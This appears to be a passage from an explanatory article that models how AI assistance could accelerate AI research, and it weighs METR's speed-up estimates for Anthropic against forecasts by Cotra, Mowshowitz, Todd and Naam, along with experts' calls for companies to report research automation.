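Suppose a company has done 100 units of research so far and does another 100 this year. Each year it does twice as much research as the year before, by hiring people and adding chips. If r is 1, its software doubles once a year. The table shows two possible outcomes after AI arrives.

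| Year | Research without AI | Software doublings if AI always doubles research | AI boost needed for two software doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.6 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 200 | 1.2 | 6-fold |
| 3 | 400 | 1.1 | 12-fold |

With a fixed boost from AI, progress jumps at first and then returns almost to its old pace, because the company reaches the harder ideas sooner. To keep progress at twice the old pace, the boost has to grow every year. Cotra argues that if Anthropic's progress has stayed at double speed for a year, AI's contribution has probably been increasing, unless more people or experiment compute sustained the pace.

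But AI's contribution may be growing for reasons outside the self-improvement loop. New models are better research assistants partly because companies train them on more chips. If that is the main reason, the speed-up will stop growing when the supply of chips does. The telling sign of an explosion would be a speed-up that rises from one period to the next while compute and staff grow no faster than before.

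Published estimates of the speed-up have risen during 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, that a later estimate was about 1.7, and that METR reached 1.9 after adding newer internal models. The rise is weak evidence that the speed-up itself is growing, because all three figures lie within METR's 95 percent interval and come mostly from adding models to the same trend rather than measuring successive periods. METR's main figure compares one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it, so it can't show whether the second slope is getting steeper.

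A better comparison would divide the period since October 2025 in two. If capability grew 1.5 times as fast as the baseline in the first half and 2.5 times as fast in the second, while compute and staff grew steadily, that would be real evidence of compounding. But each half would contain few models, so it might take another year to distinguish such a pattern from chance.

### Forecasts from the same evidence

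Cotra nevertheless thinks the METR assessment is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers have projected, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and he puts the current speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

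Both forecasts are conditional. Cotra's calculation shows how fast progress would be if the gain kept feeding back into research, but METR's data can't yet show that it does. One point in the forecasts' favor is that some skeptics of a rapid speed-up underestimated the pace this year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on research automation. He estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1 percent in March 2026 and 26 percent in August reaches 100 percent in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90 percent by January 2027, then flattens and never quite reaches 100. Neither curve accounts for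 the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate.

Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' internal data. The *AI 2027* scenario implied task horizons more than a hundred times as long as those OpenAI and Google observe, so he sees no reason to trust its date for superintelligence. His evidence is good on messy work that no program can score, where METR's is weakest. It is weaker evidence of the total speed-up, because AI can help researchers a great deal through thousands of short tasks. That may have happened at Anthropic, where one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

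In September 2026, some of the field's pioneers warned that automated research could compress years of progress into months. They think preliminary evidence suggests this, and that governments urgently need to prepare for the possibility. The coauthors of the paper, which GovAI summarizes, include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create deep learning, and Andrew Barto, who founded modern reinforcement learning with Sutton, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They give no date. Their claim is more cautious than Cotra's extrapolation, and it doesn't require the speed-up at Anthropic to be growing already.

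The coauthors want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast capability is growing, how they divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. If companies published the first two regularly, using a fixed method, readers could see whether progress speeds up as automation spreads. The third would help settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli if companies reported compute for experiments separately from compute for training. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that check midway through the assessment.
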